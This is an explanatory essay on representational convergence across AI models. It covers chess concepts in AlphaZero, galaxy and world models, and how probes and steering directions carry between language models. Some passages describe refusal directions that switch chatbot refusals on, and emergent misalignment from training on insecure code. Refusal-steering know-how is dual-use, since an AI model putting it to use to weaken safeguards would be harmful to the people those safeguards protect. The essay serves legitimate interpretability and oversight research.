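McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in this network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or how safe the king is. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with human knowledge written into it, and they wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to the vector $z$ in each layer:

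$$g(z)=w^\top z+b$$

A penalty kept most entries of $w$ at zero, so the probe had to find the concept in a small part of the network instead of working it out from the whole network. The researchers fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

Probes could detect many concepts, including complicated ones such as whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. They could also predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an $R^2$ above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Most of these concepts began to appear only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In a separate test, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. The weights given to the pieces settled close to the values that beginners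 learn, in which a rook is worth more than a knight and a queen more than either.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also failed to find some concepts, particularly those involving pawns, perhaps because the penalty made it hard to detect concepts that involve many squares.

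The rules of chess didn't determine everything AlphaZero learned. In one standard opening, the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that are about equally good according to chess theory. Two of four training runs came to prefer one reply, giving it probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two came to prefer the alternative, giving it 89% and 86%. AlphaZero's choice of first move also developed differently from that of human players. Nearly all recorded games before 1800 began with the same move, and players gradually adopted others. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down.

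### Concepts that grandmasters hadn't learned

A strong chess program might also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for them by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that its search had rejected. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more present in the chosen line at every step. They therefore looked for a direction $v$ in the network's vectors, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

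$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step }t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ comes from the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ from a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

This produced many candidates, some already known to people or relevant to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a candidate concept. They kept the concept if the weaker version then played better in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Another test compared the network's vectors for AlphaZero's games with its vectors for top human games, and removed the 27.1% of remaining concepts that weren't clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games.

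Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The share of puzzles on which each chose AlphaZero's move rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's solution was to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king, to gain space on both sides of the board. The grandmaster who studied this solution called the pawn move "not natural", but went from finding AlphaZero's moves in none of the first four puzzles on that concept to finding them in two of the four new ones.

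Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the improvement from 38% to 44% is a single puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material before the lesson, but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. The study suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered. But it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond them, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that they couldn't teach to another network.

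### Why chess is a favourable case

The reality of chess consists entirely of its rules, which determine every legal position and result, and both players can see the whole board. AlphaZero's games against itself therefore gave it the same reality that human players face, with no writer or photographer deciding what to leave out. AlphaZero and human players also share the goal of winning, so chess is an especially easy test of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

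The result supports the hypothesis and counts against the view that models learn human concepts only by copying people. But king safety matters to anyone who wants to win at chess, while many concepts that matter in alignment, such as consent or dignity, depend on facts about people that are not part of chess. Even in chess, people care about more than winning. Players admire a queen sacrifice for its beauty, but AlphaZero's training rewarded only the game's result.

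### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Astronomy is closer to the open world, because nobody wrote the rules and every telescope records only part of the light. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann et al., 2025) compared models from eleven families on galaxies observed by several instruments. Only AstroPT and Specformer learned mainly from astronomical data, AstroPT from images of galaxies and Specformer from spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. The others learned from ordinary images, video or text, so their results test whether representations learned from human data also suit galaxies.

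Linear probes could estimate a galaxy's distance, mass and rate of star formation from the models' vectors, and larger models generally gave better estimates. Models with better estimates also overlapped more in which galaxies they placed close together, though they were not more similar when measured by CKA. The overlap increased even between the image models and Specformer, whose inputs share almost no simple visual features with photographs, so it probably comes from the galaxies themselves. AstroPT, which was trained on pictures of galaxies, was no more accurate than the general models and no more similar to the rest, so training on everyday pictures worked about as well for this task.

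In one family, DINOv3, larger models instead agreed less in 18 of 27 comparisons. Borrell and colleagues left that family out of their later tests, so their positive results describe most but not all of the families they chose.

Several of the same researchers then gave 36 models pictures of the same galaxies from different telescopes, in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026). In all 139 comparisons, at least one layer agreed about neighbours more than chance would predict. To test whether this agreement extended to physical properties, they trained probes to estimate redshift, a measure of distance, from one telescope's pictures. The probes worked on new pictures from that telescope, with an average $R^2$ of 0.50. On the other telescope's pictures every $R^2$ was negative, with a median of −1.43, which is much worse than guessing the average each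 time.

Models can agree on which galaxies are alike without representing the underlying physics in the same way. Two representations can place the same galaxies near each other but encode a galaxy's distance along different directions, just as two maps can show the same towns close together but have north on different sides. The agreement persisted when Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so it must rest largely on something else. It did not grow with model size.

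### Predicting the results of actions

A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a certain action. It is trained to match the behaviour of an environment, so it might be a good candidate for convergence determined by reality. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models on five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and handling a rope. Each model had a fixed encoder, which turned images into vectors, and a new predictor, which learned how actions would change those vectors.

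The encoders came from four sources with different training methods. Early in training, the predictors usually agreed less than their encoders did. Agreement often rose as the predictors improved, but the predictors generally didn't become more like their own encoders, so the later agreement came from learning the task. The researchers also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, with a small trained adapter between them. One combination solved the maze 90% of the time, compared with 100% for each original model. On a harder task, combinations that began with the weakest of the three predictors almost always failed.

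All the encoders had trained on ordinary images, one of them with captions, so human photographs shaped the input to every predictor. The one model with a convolutional encoder never converged with the others, which had transformer encoders. It was also the worst at most of the tasks, so its architecture may not be the only reason it didn't converge. A cleaner test would train both the encoders and the predictors from scratch in the simulated world.

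### Language models after reinforcement learning

Developers of language models are already moving partly away from human data. After training a model on human text, they often train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. This training could gradually replace the model's human concepts with others that are more useful for solving the problems.

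So far, reinforcement learning seems to preserve the overall layout of a model's representations. *PRISM* (2026) compared three models before and after reinforcement learning and found a CKA above 0.998 on every type of input. Mid-training, an earlier stage of training on selected data, changed the representations much more. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) looked at individual features and found that reinforcement learning added few, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, created many and erased others.

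CKA may miss the changes that matter most here. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, also found that reinforcement learning preserved the overall layout but changed which inputs were close neighbours. Later training that pulled similar texts together didn't undo this. The evidence that models converge is strongest for close neighbours, so reinforcement learning may be changing the part of the representation that models share. The directions of individual features also drifted, slightly in ordinary training and much more in long runs. These were small open models, with at most about four billion parameters, and the largest companies can do far more reinforcement learning.

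Further training also changes models' behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well language models predicted them. Models trained only to continue text, called base models, predicted people better than versions trained further as assistants or reasoners. In the Qwen family, the gap between base models and assistants grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

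The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where people make predictable mistakes and further training rewards correct answers. In those tasks, becoming less human-like may mean becoming more accurate. The model may also still have the human concepts, since it can represent a common mistake without making it. The training target also matters. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model further trained on people's responses, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than the original model did.

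Synthetic text comes from models that learned from human data, so a model trained on it still picks up human concepts and reporting habits indirectly. Discarding answers that fail a check adds information from outside the human record, but only about what the check measures. To find out how synthetic text affects representations, researchers could train one copy of a model on human solutions to a set of problems and another copy on a model's solutions to the same problems.

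*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained 25 small models of identical design on five bodies of data, some with no natural language, including the same computer functions as C code, assembly language and binary. It compared the models' representations with brain recordings and attributed the brain-like geometry to training on natural language. But the comparison used English sentences, and a model trained only on binary code had no chance to learn what they mean.

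### If training relies less on human data

For alignment, it matters whether developers add other training after human text or replace the text entirely. A model that starts with human text probably keeps most human concepts through a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. Developers can't assume the same after very long runs. They would need to check the particular concepts they rely on, because an overall similarity score could stay high even if those concepts had changed.

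A model trained without human text would be a greater risk than one trained with it. AlphaZero shows that such a model could still learn human concepts that help with a goal people share, in an environment people know. The materials models suggest that its other concepts would depend heavily on which data its developers chose. Data about crystals or chess positions also contains no information about what people want.

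It might also have useful concepts that people lack, as AlphaZero seems to. Grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples, but only after researchers had searched for teachable ones. Chess also has a clear win, loss or draw to test ideas against. People who oversee a system in the real world would often have no such result to check its concepts against, and the concepts they couldn't learn might be the ones behind its most important decisions.

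## Carrying interpretability tools from one model to another

People overseeing AI systems could learn a new model's concepts faster if discoveries about earlier models still applied. Researchers usually build an interpretability tool for a single model and start again when a new one comes out. If models represent things in similar ways, the old tool should still work. Reusing a tool also tests convergence more strictly than similarity scores do, because the tool has to predict or change what the second model does.

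### Probes, steering directions and sparse autoencoders

Let $h$ be the vector a model computes at one layer after reading a text. A probe, like those used to find chess concepts in AlphaZero, is a direction $w$ whose score $w\cdot h$ shows whether the text has some property, such as expressing a positive opinion.

Researchers use a steering direction to change $h$ rather than to read it. To make one, they usually average the vectors for texts that have the property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. They then add a multiple of the result to $h$ while the model is running. For example, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a refusal direction in many chatbots, and adding it makes them refuse requests they would normally answer.

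A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of thousands of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each vector from a few of them:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Most of the weights $f_i(h)$ are zero for any given text. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as food or the last comma in a list. Training such a dictionary takes far more computation than making a probe or a steering direction.

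### How a linear map carries a direction

To carry a direction from model A to model B, researchers run both models on the same texts and record the pairs of vectors. They then look for a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$h_B\approx M h_A+b$$

The usual method is ridge regression, which here needs no labels for the texts. It minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The penalty limits how much the map relies on patterns that the data barely supports.

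A steering direction is the difference between two vectors, so the offset cancels and the direction in model B is simply $Mv$. Probes need a map in the opposite direction, $h_A\approx N h_B+c$. Applying A's probe to the mapped vector gives

$$w\cdot(N h_B+c)=(N^\top w)\cdot h_B+\text{constant}$$

which means that $N^\top w$ is the probe for model B.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) applied both rules to three chat models from different families, using maps fitted on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They carried tools for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models. The carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The carried steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of this loss may come from the maps,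 which predicted vectors for neutral sentences better than vectors for the texts about truth and sentiment.

The best directions for probing and steering also differed within a single model. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction changed a model's answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference of averages, for the same side effects on unrelated text. A probe sometimes detects only something that accompanies a concept, and changing that needn't affect what the model does. Two models that can share a probe therefore may not be able to share a means of control.

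### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran a much larger test in November 2026. They took 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a ridge regression map for each of the 110 ordered pairs. Then they carried three tools through the maps:

- a refusal direction, made from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions
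- a correctness direction, which scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question
- a sentiment probe, which separates positive film reviews from negative ones

They measured success as recovery, the share of the target's own effect that the carried tool reproduced:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

For refusal, $E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses 2% of them without intervention, 72% with its own refusal direction and 37% with one carried over from another model. The recovery is then (37 − 2)/(72 − 2), or 50%.

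A strong enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so the experiment also included pushes of the same strength in random directions. Some directions were chosen at random in the target model, some were random but at right angles to the target's own direction, and some were chosen at random in the source model and then passed through the map, as a real tool would be.

The results depended mainly on the texts used to fit the map. In the table below, ARC is a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong. The sentiment column gives accuracy; the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%.

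| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts from the tool's region | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| 600 questions from one mathematics dataset | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions, carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

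A tool's region is the kind of text it deals with. For the refusal direction, for example, the region is harmful and harmless instructions. The 102% result isn't meaningfully better than that of the target's own direction, since the margin of error runs from 99% to 106%. A negative score means the tool chose answers less accurately than the model did without it.

In one example, Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while adding a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. When they translated the direction with a map fitted only on ordinary questions, Llama listed the jobs as usual. When they used a map also fitted on prompts from the tool's region, Llama declined, in the same words as when they added its own refusal direction.

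The refusal figures cover 100 pairs because Mistral-7B rarely refuses even harmful requests, so it couldn't serve as a target. With the better map, refusal directions transferred equally well within and between model families. Model size didn't matter either. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

### Coverage in two dimensions

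A simplified example shows why the choice of texts matters so much. Suppose the models' vectors have only two entries, the first representing a request's topic and the second how harmful the request is. The refusal direction in model A is $\delta=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which is mostly harmfulness but partly topic. Suppose also that model B uses the same two entries, so a perfect map would leave the direction unchanged.

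Ordinary questions vary a lot in topic and hardly at all in harmfulness. Ridge regression trusts an entry only as far as the training texts vary along it. If the squared deviations along an entry add up to $s$, the map keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of it. Let $\lambda=1$, with $s=99$ for topic and $s=0.25$ for harmfulness. The map then keeps 99% of the topic part but only 20% of the harmfulness part, and the carried direction is

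$$(0.99\times0.6,\;0.20\times0.8)=(0.594,\,0.16)$$

It now points mostly along the topic direction, 38 degrees away from where it should point. Adding it to model B would change the topic more than it would cause a refusal.

Suppose we add some harmful requests to the training texts, without labeling them as harmful, so that $s$ for harmfulness rises to 19. The map then keeps 95% of the harmfulness part, the carried direction becomes $(0.594,\,0.76)$, and the error shrinks to about one degree.

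Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the length of what the map keeps divided by the length of the original direction. The original has length 1 here, so the score is 0.62 before the harmful requests and 0.96 after. For real models, the formula is

$$c=\frac{\lVert\delta S_\lambda\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad S_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X$$

where each row of $X$ is model A's vector for one training text, minus the average. The score uses nothing from model B, so researchers can check coverage before trying the tool there.

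In the experiments, refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The mathematics dataset failed because math word problems don't vary in harmfulness. Coverage depends on a text's form as well as its subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the map built from them recovered only 16% of the ARC effect, because the correctness direction works on a question followed by a possible answer and the map was built only from questions.

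The same problem appears even without an interpretability tool. Maps fitted on one subject predicted new vectors from that subject fairly well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.48, but averaged −1.94 on the other eight subjects. A single map fitted on all nine subjects scored 0.47, but a map fitted on only eight failed on the ninth, scoring −0.62.

A developer who wants to carry a deception probe to a new model needs texts on which that model represents deception, but may not know which texts those are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing where a tool operates.

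### How much the fitted map explains

They also prove that coverage is enough if the two models correspond linearly. This means that one model's vectors equal a matrix times the other's, plus an offset and random noise, on both the training texts and the tool's own texts. The carried tool then differs from the target's own tool only because of the part that the map leaves uncovered. But the proof assumes this correspondence and doesn't explain it, and shared data, a shared world or a shared design could each produce it.

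Fitting the map on texts related to the tool as well makes transfer more useful but weakens it as evidence of convergence. A map fitted on harmful and harmless requests in both models can match the two groups even if little else corresponds. Armstrong and colleagues rebuilt the refusal direction inside the target model from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. The rebuilt direction recovered 97%, against 103% for a direction transferred with the help of the same prompts, so the transfer saved no work. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence that the models share something, because that map was fitted without a collection of harmful requests.

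The result for correctness is more impressive. The added texts included right and wrong answers, but the map was given no labels to distinguish them. An ARC tool built in the target from the same unlabelled texts did worse than no tool (−14%), while the tool carried over from the source model recovered 88%. In this case, the information about which answers were right came from the source model, although this doesn't settle whether such a direction detects truth or common belief.

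### "Plato's Key"

Ridge regression can stretch some directions and shrink others, so two models may correspond linearly even if they arrange inputs quite differently. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, used a more rigid map, which can only rotate model A's vectors and scale them all by the same amount. (They count mirror images as rotations.) If $z_A$ is a vector from the donor model, its counterpart in the recipient is

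$$\hat z_B=\mu_B+sR\,(z_A-\mu_A)$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average vectors, $R$ is the rotation and $s$ the scale. Let the columns of $\tilde Z_A$ and $\tilde Z_B$ be the two models' vectors for the same training facts, minus the averages. A standard matrix factorization gives the best rotation directly:

$$\tilde Z_B\tilde Z_A^\top=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad R=UV^\top,\qquad s=\frac{\lVert\tilde Z_B\rVert}{\lVert\tilde Z_A\rVert}$$

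Given the words "The capital of Germany is", a language model normally continues with "Berlin". Its earlier layers build a vector at the word "Germany", and later layers use this vector to look up the answer. To test the transfer on factual recall, Cheng and colleagues took the donor's vector for "France", rotated and scaled it, and put it in place of the recipient's vector for "Germany". The transfer counted as a success if the recipient then answered "Paris".

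The test covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models and used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. The rotated vectors had a median success rate of 41%. Replacing the "Germany" vector with the recipient's own "France" vector worked only 55% of the time, so the rotated vectors did about three-quarters as well as the recipient's own. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

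More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression and a small trained network were each significantly better in one pair and worse in 11. Correcting the scale of the ridge map's output made it about as accurate as the rotation. Rotating from model A to B and then from B to C preserved a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. A rotation that used only 256 dimensions per model kept 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

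Rotation preserves the angles between vectors, and scaling changes every distance by the same factor. The result therefore suggests that the models share much of the overall layout of these facts, not just which ones are neighbours. The similarity scores had not established this much. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem predicts something close to this for ideal models trained on paired views, although they also proved that next-token training need not produce it.

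A rigid map can still have many parameters. A rotation of vectors with 4,096 entries, the size that Llama-3.1-8B uses, has more than eight million adjustable angles, and Cheng and colleagues fitted theirs on fewer than 5,000 facts. They tested it on new subjects, which guards against memorization, but the test facts were of the same 16 kinds as the training facts, both models already knew them, and the researchers chose the layers that worked best on a separate set of facts. The training facts therefore covered the test facts well by design, but a rotation fitted on capitals and authors might not transfer anything about deception.

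### Translation without paired texts

All these maps require running both models on the same texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) removes that requirement for embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for use in search. Its translator, vec2vec, learned from a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, with no information about which vectors corresponded.

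The translator was trained to meet three requirements at once: a second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and vectors that were close together should stay close after translation. This can succeed only if the two clouds of vectors have similar shapes, just as someone could align two unlabelled maps of Europe by matching their coastlines.

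Jha and colleagues then translated new vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. For 18 of the 20 ordered pairs of models, it was right more than 90% of the time. But in six of the 20 pairs, the vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation, so only the other 14 really test the translation.

All the training passages came from one collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The translators still mostly worked on tweets, but many did badly on medical records. One pair's score fell from 84% on the original collection to 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. So even when two models have similar geometry overall, a translation learned from one kind of text may be useless on another.

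Jha and colleagues call their claim the "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis", but it covers only models with the same training objective and type of input, so in that respect it is narrower than the original hypothesis.

### Tools that carried badly

Sparse autoencoders have been harder to reuse. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred them from small models to larger ones of the same family. The transferred autoencoders were better than random ones but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. One reason is that a small model's vectors have fewer entries, so an autoencoder transferred from it can cover only part of the larger model's space. The transferred autoencoders were still a good starting point for further training, which in one pair of models took 30–50% less computation than training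 a new autoencoder to the same quality.

Entries that respond to a sentence's structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, usually transferred fairly well. Those that respond to its meaning tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings that have no counterpart in a smaller model. If so, tools built for smaller models are most likely to miss the most specific concepts in the most capable models.

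They also took directions that make a model answer in another language and carried them between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. These directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and they generally worked better for languages more frequent in the text.

Another failed transfer shows why random controls matter. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from different families on insecure code. They then began putting code into answers to unrelated questions. In each model, Syed found an activation direction associated with this behavior. Subtracting it removed code from between 21 and 51 of the 115 test answers, depending on the model, while random directions did almost nothing in three of the four models. Directions taken from another model also worked in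 six of 12 model pairs, removing code from between 13 and 46 answers, but random directions did about as well in these tests.

Syed concludes that the carried directions have real effects but don't target the habit specifically. These results probably differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues for several reasons. Syed's maps came from only 115 prompts, while Armstrong and colleagues used more than 5,000. Syed also tested whether the directions could suppress a habit of inserting code, whereas Armstrong and colleagues tested whether they could make a model refuse politely. Almost any disturbance might break the code habit, but a random one is very unlikely to produce a polite refusal, so tests that create a new behaviour are more convincing than tests that suppress one.

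Other comparisons are hard to interpret because the tools have little effect even in the model they were made for. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal of all 20 ordered pairs among five models. Directions carried over from another model succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the carried directions wasn't statistically significant. The target's own directions beat the baseline by only about two points, so there was little effect to transfer.

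The most surprising success is a transfer from a language model to image generators. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) took a direction from Llama 3.1 that separates unsafe scene descriptions from safe ones and carried it to several generators, using maps fitted only on harmless text. In FLUX.1 schnell, a ridge map reduced the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe from 30.7% to 11.0%. The generator's own direction reduced it to 8.5%, and a random direction only to 28.1%. A rotation map reduced it to 3.8%, but rotations considerably damaged image quality in some generators. In two other generators, random directions also removed a large share of the unsafe images.

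However, Poppi and colleagues applied the direction to the part of the generator that processes the prompt. That part is a model trained on human text, so this isn't really transfer from language to vision.

### Whether interpretability is "probably solvable"

Two days after "Plato's Key" appeared, Andrew Trask drew sweeping conclusions from it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026). One is that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal computations, is probably solvable. Trask argues that researchers now know where concepts are well enough to move them from one network to another, which is possible only if concepts are stable and organized. He concludes that developers could find, isolate and remove dangerous capabilities.

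The argument is right that a stable layout would help. If every training run produced a completely new layout, nothing learned about one model would help with the next. When findings transfer, researchers can build on earlier work and study small open models before applying what they learn to larger ones.

But researchers can move a representation between models without understanding it. Cheng and colleagues transplanted the vector for "France" without knowing what any of its thousands of entries meant. If two models turn out to have the same representations, researchers will have only one set to interpret instead of two, but they will still have to interpret it.

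Trask also writes that networks end up with the same neurons even when their developers swap the datasets. "Plato's Key" does not show that models have the same neurons. A neuron corresponds to a single entry of a vector, and a rotation generally spreads each entry of the donor's vector across many entries of the recipient's. If the models had the same neurons in a different order, reordering the entries would be enough. The experiment also did not swap datasets. It used released language models, whose developers all rely heavily on text from the web.

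To remove a dangerous capability, developers would have to find a direction that corresponds to it, and also know that the model has no other way of doing the same thing and that nothing useful depends on the part they remove. "Plato's Key" replaced one vector to change one answer, and even the recipient's own vectors failed 45% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested their approach on sparse autoencoders or on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation together. An explanation of how a model plans or deceives would probably involve circuits.

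So the evidence supports the weaker conclusion that progress in interpretability will be partly reusable from one model to another. How much there will be to reuse depends on how well researchers can understand any single model.

### Why success fits both explanations

Nearly all the models in these studies learned from human text, and often from the same text. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a linear map exists between models that share training data and a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. Steering directions transferred from the smaller Gemma 2 model to the larger one worked nearly as the larger model's own did, but the paper left open whether directions transfer between model families. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) transferred directions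 for behaviours such as flattery between Llama 3 models of different sizes, and also assumes that models in a family share much of their training data.

Interpretability tools can transfer between model families, so transfer doesn't require an identical training set. But different companies' collections of web pages overlap, and the people who wrote those pages have the same habits. A probe for "black" could transfer perfectly between two models trained on separate halves of the sheep text, and both models would still estimate the share of black sheep at 61%.

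These tools mostly concern human decisions and conventions. Developers decide which requests a chatbot should refuse, often in similar ways, and train their models accordingly. The refusal direction is therefore a poor candidate for a concept determined by reality. Shared data and training methods more easily explain why it transfers almost perfectly between models. People also decide which cities are capitals, and a model could hardly learn this without human records.

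The explanations predict different failures. If convergence is data-determined, even tools for physical things should fail on a model trained on a new kind of data. If it is reality-determined, only tools for human matters, such as refusal or flattery, should fail on that model. If it is design-determined, tools should fail on a model with a new architecture. There is little evidence on this last prediction, since almost all the language models tested are transformers.

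Chen and colleagues found that language directions transferred better when the language was more common in the text, perhaps simply because models learn rare languages less well. This result doesn't clearly support the data explanation over the reality explanation, because both models had the same training data and neither explanation predicts convergence on things that models haven't properly learned.

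### An experiment with storms

Weather would make a good test because people write about it and instruments record it. Researchers could train one transformer on diaries, letters and news reports, leaving out tables of measurements. They could train another of the same design only on weather station readings of pressure, temperature, humidity and wind, to predict the next reading. They could pair the texts with the readings by date and place, so a diary entry from Lisbon on a certain day would go with the Lisbon readings up to that day.

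The researchers would fit a map on days without storms, so that it couldn't learn to match stormy entries with stormy readings. They would then find the direction for an approaching storm in the text model, use the map to carry it to the instrument model, and add it there. If the tool worked, the instrument model would predict falling pressure and stronger wind. Random directions and wrongly paired days would serve as controls.

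Success here would be hard to explain by shared data, because the instrument model was trained on no text. Shared design could still explain it, so the researchers would also need to compare two text models trained on the same diaries but with different architectures. If the direction carried over in both comparisons, that would favour the reality explanation. If it carried over only between the text models, that would point to the data, and if it carried over only between the two transformers, that would point to the design.

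A failed transfer would mean little unless the instrument model had a working storm direction of its own and the coverage score was high. With a low score, the map might be at fault. Transfer would also probably be partial, so it would be best to compare it with the recovery between two text models of the same design trained on separate sets of diaries, which shows how well the method works when the data is of the same kind.

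The researchers could repeat the test with other concepts, such as frost, drought, public holidays and bad luck. The instruments record almost no trace of the last two, so only text models should share them. The interesting cases are in between, such as "pleasant weather", which depends partly on temperature and partly on what people enjoy. Many concepts that matter for alignment are mixed in this way.

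## Comparing models with people: concepts and values

People learn about nearly everything, from storms to sheep, partly through their own senses and partly from what others tell them. If a model has concepts like people's, it may have copied them from human text and photographs, or the model and people may have formed the same concepts because both learned about the same world. Comparing values is more complicated because a model can represent what people care about without acting on it.

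### Odd one out among 1,854 objects

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Given a strawberry, a lettuce and a fire engine, someone who goes by kind will pick the fire engine, and someone who goes by colour will pick the lettuce. Du, Fu and colleagues gave this task to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024). ChatGPT-3.5 read a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 looked at photographs. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets drawn from 1,854 everyday objects, or 0.44% of all possible triplets. The researchers compared the results with a similar number of judgments from 12,340 people.

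They summarized each set of choices by giving every object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, none of them negative and most of them zero. The similarity of two objects is the inner product $s_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$, and the chance that $k$ is the odd one out is

$$P(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Suppose the similarity is 2 for the strawberry and the lettuce, 1 for the strawberry and the fire engine, and 0 for the lettuce and the fire engine. The fire engine is then the odd one out 67% of the time, the lettuce 24% and the strawberry 9%. An algorithm adjusts the lists until these chances fit the actual choices as well as possible.

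Each position in the lists is a dimension, and the objects that score high on it usually have something obvious in common, such as being food, animals or vehicles. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier research had found for people, so the equal number isn't a finding. The dimensions did overlap in content, with 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's having a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. ChatGPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape, while Gemini had some for shape but none for particular colours such as red or black. People also used more dimensions for each object, typically 7 to 13, compared with 3 to 8 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

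These dimensions describe the models' answers, and the models' internal vectors may be less human-like. Du and colleagues checked this in open models, using 48 of the objects. For Qwen2-VL, which takes images, similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those based on the vectors in its image-processing part correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which takes only text, the figures were 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for vectors.

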